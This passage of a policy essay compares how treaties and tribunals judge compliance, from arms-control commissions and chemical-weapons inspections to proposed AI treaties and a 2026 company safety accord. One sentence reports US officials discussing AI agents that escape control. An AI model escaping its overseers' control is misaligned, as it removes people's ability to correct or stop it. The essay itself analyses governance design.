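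The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has nine members. Iran appoints three, the United States appoints three, and those six choose three more, in practice from other countries. If they cannot agree, an appointing authority chooses. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration named Charles Moons, the president of the Dutch Supreme Court, as the first appointing authority. Most claims went to three-member chambers, each made up of one member appointed by each government and a third-country member as chair.

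Within a year, Iran tried to remove one of the neutral members, Nils Mangård of Sweden, but Moons rejected the attempt. In 1983 an Iranian member, Jahangir Sani, stopped taking part and resigned while his chamber was completing several awards. Mangård and the American member, Richard Mosk, signed without him and recorded why his signature was missing. When Mosk was leaving, the tribunal adopted what lawyers call the Mosk rule, under which a member who resigns must still finish any case whose main hearing he has attended.

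The worst moment came in September 1984, when two Iranian members physically attacked Mangård at the tribunal's offices. The president suspended all hearings, and the United States challenged both men. Iran replaced them before Moons had to rule on the challenges, and the tribunal resumed work within months. It went on to close more than 3,900 cases.

The tribunal's design helps to explain this record. Neither government could empty the neutral seats, and an outsider decided challenges to members. But both governments also wanted the tribunal to work. Iran had recovered some of its frozen assets under the deal, and the United States needed somewhere to send claims it had removed from its own courts. Successful American claimants were paid from an account that began with $1 billion of Iranian money, which Iran had to top up whenever it fell below $500 million. Iran could not have protected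 that money by walking out. Few treaties could hold something this valuable from each side, and the account would have been little use if the tribunal had needed secret evidence from inside Iran.

### Do fixed terms protect judges?

Appointing judges for fixed terms is supposed to free them from the governments that chose them. *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), by Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, examines this idea and argues that governments designing an international court can maximise at most two of three qualities. Independence means that judges decide without outside pressure. Accountability means that governments can check the judges, mainly by denying them another term. Transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted.

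A judge who wants another term and votes in public has a reason to please governments. Secret votes remove much of that pressure but make the court less transparent. Limiting judges to a single term also removes it, but governments then can't check a judge by denying reappointment. The European Court of Human Rights has used single nine-year terms since 2010, and its judges' votes are public.

The Appellate Body combined renewable terms with anonymous opinions. Anonymity gave its members little protection because each report named the three people who had heard the appeal. When the United States opposed Chang's second term in 2016, it cited reports that he and two colleagues had signed, and held him responsible for them without knowing how he had voted. A single longer term would have protected him better.

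It would not have protected the Appellate Body. After 2017 the United States was no longer punishing particular judges, and it refused even candidates who had never ruled on anything. Dunoff and Pollack's argument is about pressure on individual judges, so it does not cover a government that wants no judges at all. Fixed terms are a weakness against such a government because they guarantee vacancies for it to block. Longer terms slow the blockade, but only a rule about succession can stop it.

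### Keeping the seats full

| Repair | Existing example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Members stay until successors take over | Judges of the International Court of Justice | A government that likes the current members can keep them by blocking successors |
| Someone else appoints after a deadline | The neutral members of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | Governments may not accept judges whom an outsider chose |
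| Reserve members | At the Nuremberg trial, each of the four Allied powers appointed a judge and an alternate | The reserves run out if the blockade lasts |

The first repair would have kept the Appellate Body working in 2019, when it had willing judges but no successors. But the United States had objected even to a milder practice, in which members whose terms had ended finished the appeals they had already begun. It said that only the governments could extend a judge's service. Negotiators would therefore have to put the rule in the treaty. The rule would also need a deadline, because without one a government happy with the current judges could keep them in place for decades.

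In an agreement with many parties, elections can prevent deadlock over appointments, as a deadline does. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the judges of the International Court of Justice by majority vote, and the Council's permanent members have no veto. The United Kingdom, a permanent member, lost its seat on the court in 2017. Two states cannot outvote each other, so A and B would need an appointing authority.

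Reserve members are the easiest fix to agree on, because governments choose them at the start, when goodwill is probably highest. With three reserves, a body of seven would fall below three members only after eight people had left. Reserves can also fill in when members are ill, so proposing them does not imply that anyone expects sabotage.

Kaushik and Mann point out that amending the WTO's dispute rules requires consensus, so the United States could veto any of these repairs there.

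## How do arms control and environmental treaties judge compliance?

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had no review panel. If one government suspected the other of cheating, the two discussed it in a joint commission with no third country present. Treaties with many members usually have a council or committee vote on compliance. In those treaties, the size of the majority required matters more than who appoints the members, because it determines whether an accused government and its allies can block a case.

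### Commissions without a neutral

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972. It mainly served the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The commission had no chair to break a tie and settled matters only when both governments agreed. In one of its agreed statements, about radar tests, the two sides said they would bring any future ambiguities to the commission and resolve them "on a mutually acceptable basis".

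In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), two former heads of the US side of the Standing Consultative Commission defended the commission's record. By then it had completed 15 sessions, and the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance. Sidney Graybeal, the former commissioner, thought it helped that the meetings were private, because a government could ask about something odd without outsiders immediately concluding that the other side had broken the treaty.

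One of the eight questions was about an air defence radar that the Soviets seemed to be testing against ballistic missiles, which the treaty prohibited. The Americans raised the issue without revealing how they knew, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. Graybeal thought only one Soviet complaint was legitimate. It concerned shelters that the United States had put over missile silos during building work, which hid the silos from satellites. The Americans later made the shelters smaller. Graybeal was defending his own work, but in both cases the accused government could easily change what it was doing without admitting anything.

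### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A harder dispute followed in 1983, when American satellites spotted an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because one deep inland could help run a nationwide missile defence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), this one was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

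The United States pressed the matter in the commission and elsewhere for more than five years. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it ruled out new strategic arms agreements until the radar came down. It also threatened to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend the treaty. An American options paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing might look weak.

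Some Soviet officials already knew that the Americans were right. They conceded in an internal note from December 1986 that the radar faced the wrong way. In August 1988 Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms control official, indicated over a private lunch that his side recognised it was in the wrong place, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Meanwhile, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered to dismantle the radar if the two sides agreed on a period in which neither would leave the ABM Treaty, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, though he preferred to turn it into an international space centre.

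Construction stopped in October 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Mikhail Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to take the radar down without conditions, and a month later Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the first signs of demolition in May 1990, about seven years after the discovery.

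The commission gave the Americans a place to raise their complaint, but it probably did little to get the radar dismantled. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling it would open the way to a strategic arms treaty and let Moscow demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England. A neutral panel could have settled the question of the radar's location with a map, but would have needed longer to determine its purpose. Shevardnadze implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders, who took years to learn the truth. A neutral ruling might have changed Soviet policy sooner if those leaders had found it harder to dismiss than an American accusation, but that is a guess.

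The Americans could wait because the radar was still unfinished after about a decade of construction. In the data centre dispute, B might finish its model before the commission held its second session.

### New START and what remains of it

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. *New START ABA*, the State Department's article-by-article analysis, explains that the commission had to meet whenever either side asked, and normally at least twice a year. Either side could put any compliance question on the agenda. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) adds that the two sides could use the commission to change technical procedures, but not substantive rights or obligations.

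New START required a meeting to be held no later than 45 days after the date a party had requested, but it had no remedy if the other party didn't attend. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the two sides were due to discuss them in Cairo in November 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Russia called off the session the day before because of a decision "at the political level". An American official had given Mexico much the same explanation in the sugar dispute.

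Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits on weapons. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) said that the United States could not certify Russian compliance, because Russia had neither allowed inspections nor convened the treaty's commission since 2022. Russia had complained that its own inspectors could not get proper access to American sites. Each government judged the other's compliance, and no third party had the power to decide which complaint was justified.

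New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. On the same day, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level talks between their armed forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). They also have an agreement to notify each other of missile launches, which the Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* suggests extending to China, France and the United Kingdom. In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limiting weapons or managing the risks. For now, the United States and Russia have no commission in which to raise complaints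 about the size of each other's arsenals.

### Voting on inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes it very hard to stop an inspection. Under Article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The head of the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, chooses the inspectors and may give the accused government as little as 12 hours' notice of their arrival. The Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members vote against the inspection because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

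Three quarters of 41, rounded up, is 31. If both A and B were on the Council, 39 members could vote, and B would need 31 of their votes to stop the inspection. If nine members abstained, the inspection would go ahead. The short deadline also helps A, since few diplomats could get instructions from their capitals overnight.

B still has some protection. It can shield equipment and data unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can refuse to admit an observer from A, although the inspectors must record the refusal. If the Council later decides that A abused its right, it can consider making A pay some of the costs.

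The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would make it harder to start an inspection than to continue one. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, so the accused state could avoid one if 22 members voted no or abstained. An earlier draft required only a simple majority, but China got the number raised in the last weeks of negotiation in 1996. After the inspectors' first progress report, due within 25 days, the inspection would continue unless a majority of the Council voted to end it.

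Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban treaty can't yet be judged on their record. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the convention, and the test ban treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. An inspection could help settle such allegations.

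No government has used the chemical weapons convention's challenge inspection procedure, even though the voting rule is easy and governments have had occasions to use it. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention without requesting an inspection. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. A government may hesitate because the inspectors might find nothing, which would embarrass the accuser and seem to clear the accused. It may also fear a retaliatory request.

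### Judging Syria by vote

The inspectors report facts, and the Executive Council then considers whether anyone has broken the convention. The burden is again on the accuser at this stage, because the Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28, to act on a matter of substance. A government that could not get the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection might still get 14 members to block a finding against it.

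In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that assigned blame for chemical attacks in Syria. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a veto, so in 2018 the members voted, over Russia's objections, to let the OPCW's own staff identify attackers. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that these investigators found reasonable grounds to hold Syrian forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council then adopted a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions.

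The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than the Council needed, so it would have failed if two of those members had abstained. In April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

A vote like this depends on having many members. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* borrows both challenge inspections and an Executive Council, but the Council would start with only the United States and China as members, so any majority would require both to agree.

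### The Iran deal, step by step

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a small panel, but was designed so that nobody could gain much by blocking the panel. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the UN, the United States and the EU lifted sanctions. The other parties were Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China, the United States and the EU.

A dispute went first to the Joint Commission, which included all eight parties and had 15 days to resolve it. Either side could then take it to a three-member Advisory Board, with one member appointed by each side and a third who was independent. Foreign ministers could consider the dispute at the same time. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, and the commission then had up to five days to consider it. The deal did not say who would appoint the third member if the two sides disagreed, or what would happen if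 one side appointed nobody. In most of the trade agreements covered earlier, that gap would have stopped the process. Here the deadlines still applied unless everyone agreed to extend them, so an empty seat would deprive the complainant of an opinion but would not delay the dispute.

After those 35 days, a complainant that still considered the violation serious could notify the UN Security Council. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. This meant that Britain or France could bring the sanctions back alone, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. The WTO's negative consensus rule works on the same principle.

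The deal had a similar rule for suspicious sites. If Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency could not agree on access within 14 days, five of the eight members of the Joint Commission could decide what Iran had to do, even if Iran, Russia and China all objected.

The first attempt to use the sanctions clause came in August 2020, from the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier. It claimed that it could still trigger the clause because the Security Council's resolution named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, its president declined to act, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

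Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint against Iran on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, 30 days after the complaint.

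Russia, China and Iran said that the return of the sanctions was void. They argued that the Europeans had themselves broken the deal by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits and by keeping some of their own sanctions past October 2023, when they were due to lift them. They also argued that the Europeans had skipped steps of the dispute process. The Europeans replied that they had started that process in January 2020 and that Iran's violations were far more serious. On 18 October, when the Security Council's resolution was due to expire, Russia, China and Iran declared that it had ended, along with its sanctions clause. Russia and China also opposed reviving the committee that had supervised the old sanctions.

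No neutral body ruled on whether the Europeans had met the conditions for using the clause. The deal gave no body the power to do so, and no Advisory Board is known to have met. Even an automatic rule needs someone to accept that the right party has triggered it in the right way. The Council's president and UN officials did not accept this in 2020 but did in 2025. A short ruling on whether the Europeans had met the conditions might have weakened the case against the sanctions, though Russia would have had little reason to accept it.

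### Kyoto's judges and the Paris committee

Governments have gone further towards neutral judgement on climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. The treaty's governments elected the ten members of its standing body, the enforcement branch, to serve as individuals and not as delegates.

Five of the branch's ten seats went to the UN's regional groups, one to small island states, two to industrialised countries and two to developing countries. In practice, this normally gave industrialised countries four seats and developing countries six. A decision needed the support of three quarters of those voting, including a majority of both industrialised-country and developing-country members. With all ten voting, six members from developing countries and two from industrialised countries could supply the eight votes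 needed for three quarters, but two out of four was not a majority of the industrialised-country members. At least three of those members therefore had to agree before the branch could penalise an industrialised country.

Teams of experts reviewed each country's reports and referred any problem the country had not fixed to the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch, so no government had to accuse another to start a case. In April 2008 the branch suspended Greece from trading emission allowances because of flaws in its system for measuring emissions, and it restored Greece's rights that November. It later suspended Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine, among others, and restored their rights after they fixed their problems. Suspension had some force because countries could earn money by selling spare allowances.

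The branch never judged the most serious case, which was Canada's. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they had risen well above that level. In December 2011 it gave notice that it would leave the protocol, which the United States had never joined. Canada's environment minister said leaving would save about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the final count of Canada's emissions.

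The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each government choose its own target and gave the compliance committee much less power. The agreement requires the 12-member committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case by itself if a government fails to submit a target or a required report. It needs the government's consent to look into serious and persistent flaws in a report. It cannot rule that a target is too weak or penalise a government for missing one.

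Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, whose compliance committee cannot punish members. This suggests that governments sign more readily when they face no punishment, though the agreement also differed from the Kyoto Protocol in many other ways. Despite the mild rules, the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

The table shows what an accused government would need to block each step.

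| Step | Rule | What the accused needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: starting an inspection | Goes ahead unless three quarters of all members object | 31 of 41 votes against |
| Chemical weapons: acting on a violation | Two thirds of all members must approve | 14 of 41 voting no or abstaining |
| Test ban: starting an inspection | 30 of 51 members must approve | 22 of 51 voting no or abstaining |
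| Test ban: ending an inspection after the first progress report | Continues unless a majority of all members objects | 26 of 51 votes against |
| Iran deal: access to a suspicious site | Five of eight members must approve | 4 of 8 withholding support |
| Iran deal: return of UN sanctions | Happens unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted | 9 of 15 votes for lifting, and no veto |
| Kyoto: imposing a penalty | Three quarters of those voting, and a majority in each camp | 3 of 10 votes against, or half of either camp |

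### Will rivals let neutrals judge their security?

A sceptic would say this history shows that governments avoid binding judgement by neutral panels. In half a century of nuclear treaties, neither Washington nor Moscow ever gave a neutral panel the power to rule on its weapons. The chemical weapons and test ban treaties leave the final judgement to governments, and the Iran deal's panel could only advise. The panels in this group that could make binding rulings dealt with emissions, and Canada left the treaty before they could reach its case.

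A sceptic could give three reasons why states are less willing to accept outside rulings on weapons than on trade. A government that loses a trade dispute can change a tariff and recover, but one that accepts a mistaken ruling about weapons may leave itself exposed to attack. The best evidence often comes from spying, which neither side wants to show to outsiders. A powerful state can also respond to a violation without anyone's permission, so it gains less from a court than a weak state does.

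The mood among the great powers in 2026 supports this view. At their November summit, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, found the pushback against international norms and courts the most interesting part of the summit's declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

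Rivals have sometimes let neutrals judge military conduct. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Several fishermen were killed or wounded, and Britain came close to war. The two governments agreed to put the facts and the question of blame to five admirals. Britain, Russia, France and the United States would each provide one, and those four would choose the fifth. If they could not agree, the Emperor of Austria would choose. In February 1905 the commission reported that there had been no torpedo boats and that the Russian admiral had not been justified in opening fire. It softened the finding by adding that this did not discredit him as an officer. Russia paid compensation.

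The North Sea case shows only that rivals have accepted neutral judgement of a past incident when the alternative was a war that neither wanted. The case concerned the events of a single night, and neither government had to open a weapons programme to inspection. Russia was also already losing to Japan and badly needed to avoid a second war.

The United States, Russia and China have also given up vetoes over security matters. All three belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so none of them could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. Russia and China also agreed in 2015 to a sanctions clause that they could not veto. It is less clear how much these concessions matter in practice. No country has requested a challenge inspection of a great power, and Russia and China rejected the sanctions clause when the Europeans used it. The two votes that led to penalties concerned Syria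 and Iran. Russia could not protect either country, but no such vote has yet gone against Russia, China or the United States over its own weapons.

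## Who judges compliance in existing AI agreements and proposals?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents, but not to any limit on AI development that a panel could apply. Other AI agreements leave judgement of compliance to governments or to the companies themselves. Two draft treaties specify a judge, but under one of them a dispute between the United States and China would go to a council made up of those two countries.

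Presidents Trump and Xi announced a dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit in September 2026. A few days later, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed an accord on safety controls. Twenty-nine countries had signed an agreement in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024.

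Both draft treaties come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

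| Text | Who judges a breach | Who appoints them | Vote needed | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| White House accord | The company's own staff, an outside auditor and a committee of its board | The company | Not specified | Not specified |
| WAICO agreement | Not mentioned in official summaries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
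| Council of Europe convention | The governments in dispute, with help from a conference of all members | Each government | Not specified | They keep negotiating or agree on another peaceful method |
| MIRI draft agreement | A council of the United States and China | The draft names both members | Both must agree | No finding, but states may act alone |
| The book's draft treaty | A council of 15 governments | Five have permanent seats, and all the treaty's members elect the other ten | A majority | No finding, but states may act alone |

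### The US–China channel

The White House announced the dialogue and the channel in three sentences, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, do so again by November, and set up a channel for incidents. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) notes that the document doesn't specify which agencies will run the channel, how it will work or which incidents it will cover. China's one-page statement also gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

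The channel may not need a judge for its most likely uses. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Both governments want to stop those. But if American officials suspected China of being behind an incident, they would be asking the government they suspected. The Standing Consultative Commission of the 1970s had no neutral member either, but it served a treaty with limits, so each side could at least name the clause it thought the other had broken.

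Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control (Global Times: *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne: *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

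A panel would struggle to apply the promise to keep a human "involved", because that could mean approving each strike or only switching on a system that then picks its own targets. The two governments would have to agree on which they meant before anyone could judge a breach.

The American government does not currently want an international body to judge compliance with AI rules. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

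### Companies that choose their own auditors

The White House accord is a promise by companies, not an agreement between governments. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which has four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology.
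- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The company chooses its auditor and its own directors decide what to do about the auditor's report, which is like letting the respondent in a dispute appoint the whole panel. The accord has no rule for cases where the auditor considers a model unsafe and the directors disagree, so the directors' decision would presumably stand.

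The accord's wording is also weak. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements that the US government negotiates with companies over risky foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and the article finds the word "will" only in their promise to meet regularly. This reading is slightly harsh, because the companies also describe themselves as committed to the controls, but they face no penalty for dropping them.

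Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing giving the group a role in enforcing the accord. The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which is around the start of February 2027.

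Outside auditors could still help a treaty panel, because their records would exist before any dispute began. But in the data centre dispute, A would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen and paid by B's company.

### WAICO and the Council of Europe

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a new intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI, but official summaries of its founding agreement don't mention a compliance panel. They cover only its purposes, legal status and headquarters. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) lists aims such as cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. Neither it nor Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions limits on AI, voting or disputes.

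WAICO's membership would also be a problem. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, but not the United States. In the South China Sea case, China objected to the judge who appointed an arbitrator to the seat it had left empty, because he was Japanese. The United States could make a stronger objection to an appointing authority based in Shanghai.

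Article 29 of the Council of Europe's AI convention covers disputes. Governments that disagree about the convention must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. They can take the dispute to the conference of all the convention's members, which helps them reach a friendly settlement but can't impose one. If one government refused every method the other proposed, the dispute would continue. Each member sets up its own bodies to oversee AI at home.

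Even if the convention created a panel, the panel would have few questions about frontier AI to rule on, because parties to the convention need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* includes the convention in a patchwork of AI instruments limited by narrow scope, limited membership or a lack of enforcement.

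Under the European Union's binding AI law, the European Commission can fine companies that provide general-purpose models, and the companies can challenge the fines before the EU's Court of Justice. The law applies to companies that sell in Europe, but it does not bind the US or Chinese governments.

### A dispute between the United States and China

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If it were in force, American analysts might conclude that a Chinese data centre had secretly exceeded the limit.

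Under Article XI, the United States notifies China, the Executive Council and the Director-General, who runs the treaty's technical body. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The drafters chose five days because AI changes quickly; the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten. On the fifth day, China replies that the chips were serving existing models to customers.

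The United States then asks the Executive Council for a ruling, which requires both members to agree. China votes against, so there is no finding. The draft doesn't require an accused member to step aside, but such a rule would hardly help, because the United States would then be the only judge of its own complaint.

The United States could instead ask for a challenge inspection of the site, but that also needs China's vote. Even if China agreed to an inspection, it would have to approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of inspectors acceptable to each side, but if China approved nobody, the inspection would fail for the same reason that NAFTA's panels failed when there was no roster.

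The technical body cannot break the deadlock. The United States and China jointly appoint its Director-General for four years, fund the body, and can each veto its decisions. Article III has no rule for a vacancy, so the post would stay empty if they could not agree on a successor. Either government could therefore keep it vacant by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

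A week after its complaint, the United States would have received a denial but no ruling. Article XII would then let it act alone if it had "credible evidence" of a forbidden attempt to build superintelligence. It should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but it could go on to launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the data centre. China would have promised not to retaliate against a measured and properly targeted attack. If China thought the attack went too far, it could complain to the Executive Council, where the United States would have a veto.

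In their notes on Article XI, the drafters hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before using force. But a dispute between the two founding members would usually produce no ruling.

The same two vetoes work much better for training runs that a government declares in advance. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a run can't start if either refuses. A deadlock therefore blocks a declared run, though it protects a government that trains in secret.

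The drafters chose this design because they wanted decisions to depend on few governments, so that the rules could change quickly, and because they doubted that either power would rely on anyone else's verification. Each power would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned. Article XI would also work reasonably well against a third country, as long as neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to protect that country. The Council can admit more members, but under the present voting rule each new member would also have a veto.

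### Fifteen votes instead of two

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It has almost the same disputes article but a very different council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the treaty's members elect ten other governments for two-year terms. Each government on the council has one vote and no veto. A majority can rule that the treaty has been breached or order an inspection.

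If all 15 members vote, a finding against China needs eight votes. China can vote in its own case, so it would need seven other members to vote no or abstain to block the finding.

China would need fewer allies to block a decision by boycotting the meeting than by voting against it. The council can't meet without two thirds of its 15 members, so if China and five others stayed away, the remaining nine would be one short. The American commissioners stopped the Jay Treaty's debt commission in 1799 in much the same way. The draft is also unclear about whether six votes would be enough to find a breach at a meeting of ten.

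The two drafts also have opposite default rules for declared training runs. Under the book's draft, a run can go ahead if the treaty's agency has not responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. Under the MIRI agreement, a run cannot go ahead if either inspector has not responded.

A council of 15 could rule against the United States or China, which is a serious advantage over a council of two, but this would also make both countries less likely to join. The present American government has rejected much weaker forms of international control. Both drafts still let the accused government object to inspectors, so even a majority of eight could have difficulty getting inspectors into the data centre.

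### Evidence and judgement

Papers on verification are mainly about gathering evidence rather than judging it. The book's draft lists several ways to find out what a set of chips has been used for, including measuring power, heat and network traffic, putting monitoring devices on the chips, and rerunning a declared task to see whether the results match.

Suppose China has permission for a training run below 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the United States says the run went over. Inspectors know that the run used 400 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 for ten weeks. At full speed, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so 400 of them could have performed 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in ten weeks. Training runs never reach full speed. The total would be 0.96 × 10<sup>24</sup> at 40% of full speed, just inside the limit, and 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> at 50%, which would be a clear breach.

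The inspectors may do their work perfectly and still not settle the dispute if they can establish only that the chips ran at between 40% and 50%. Someone has to choose a standard of proof, because the United States might win if it must show that a breach is more likely than not, but will lose if it must prove one beyond reasonable doubt. Someone also has to decide what follows if China has kept poor records, since exact logs would have answered the question.

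Neither draft treaty sets a standard of proof for finding a breach. "Credible information" is enough for an inspection, and "credible evidence" for the use of force. The two phrases are nearly the same, even though a mistaken air strike could start a war rather than just waste some time, as a mistaken inspection would.

If a government breaks the training limits without authorisation, both drafts assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove its intentions. They leave more room for argument about whether several smaller runs on one model count together.

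The same gap could appear in systems built on audits. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. An auditor could report that a company had skipped a required test, but a treaty would still have to name someone to decide whether the company's government had therefore broken its promise to another government.

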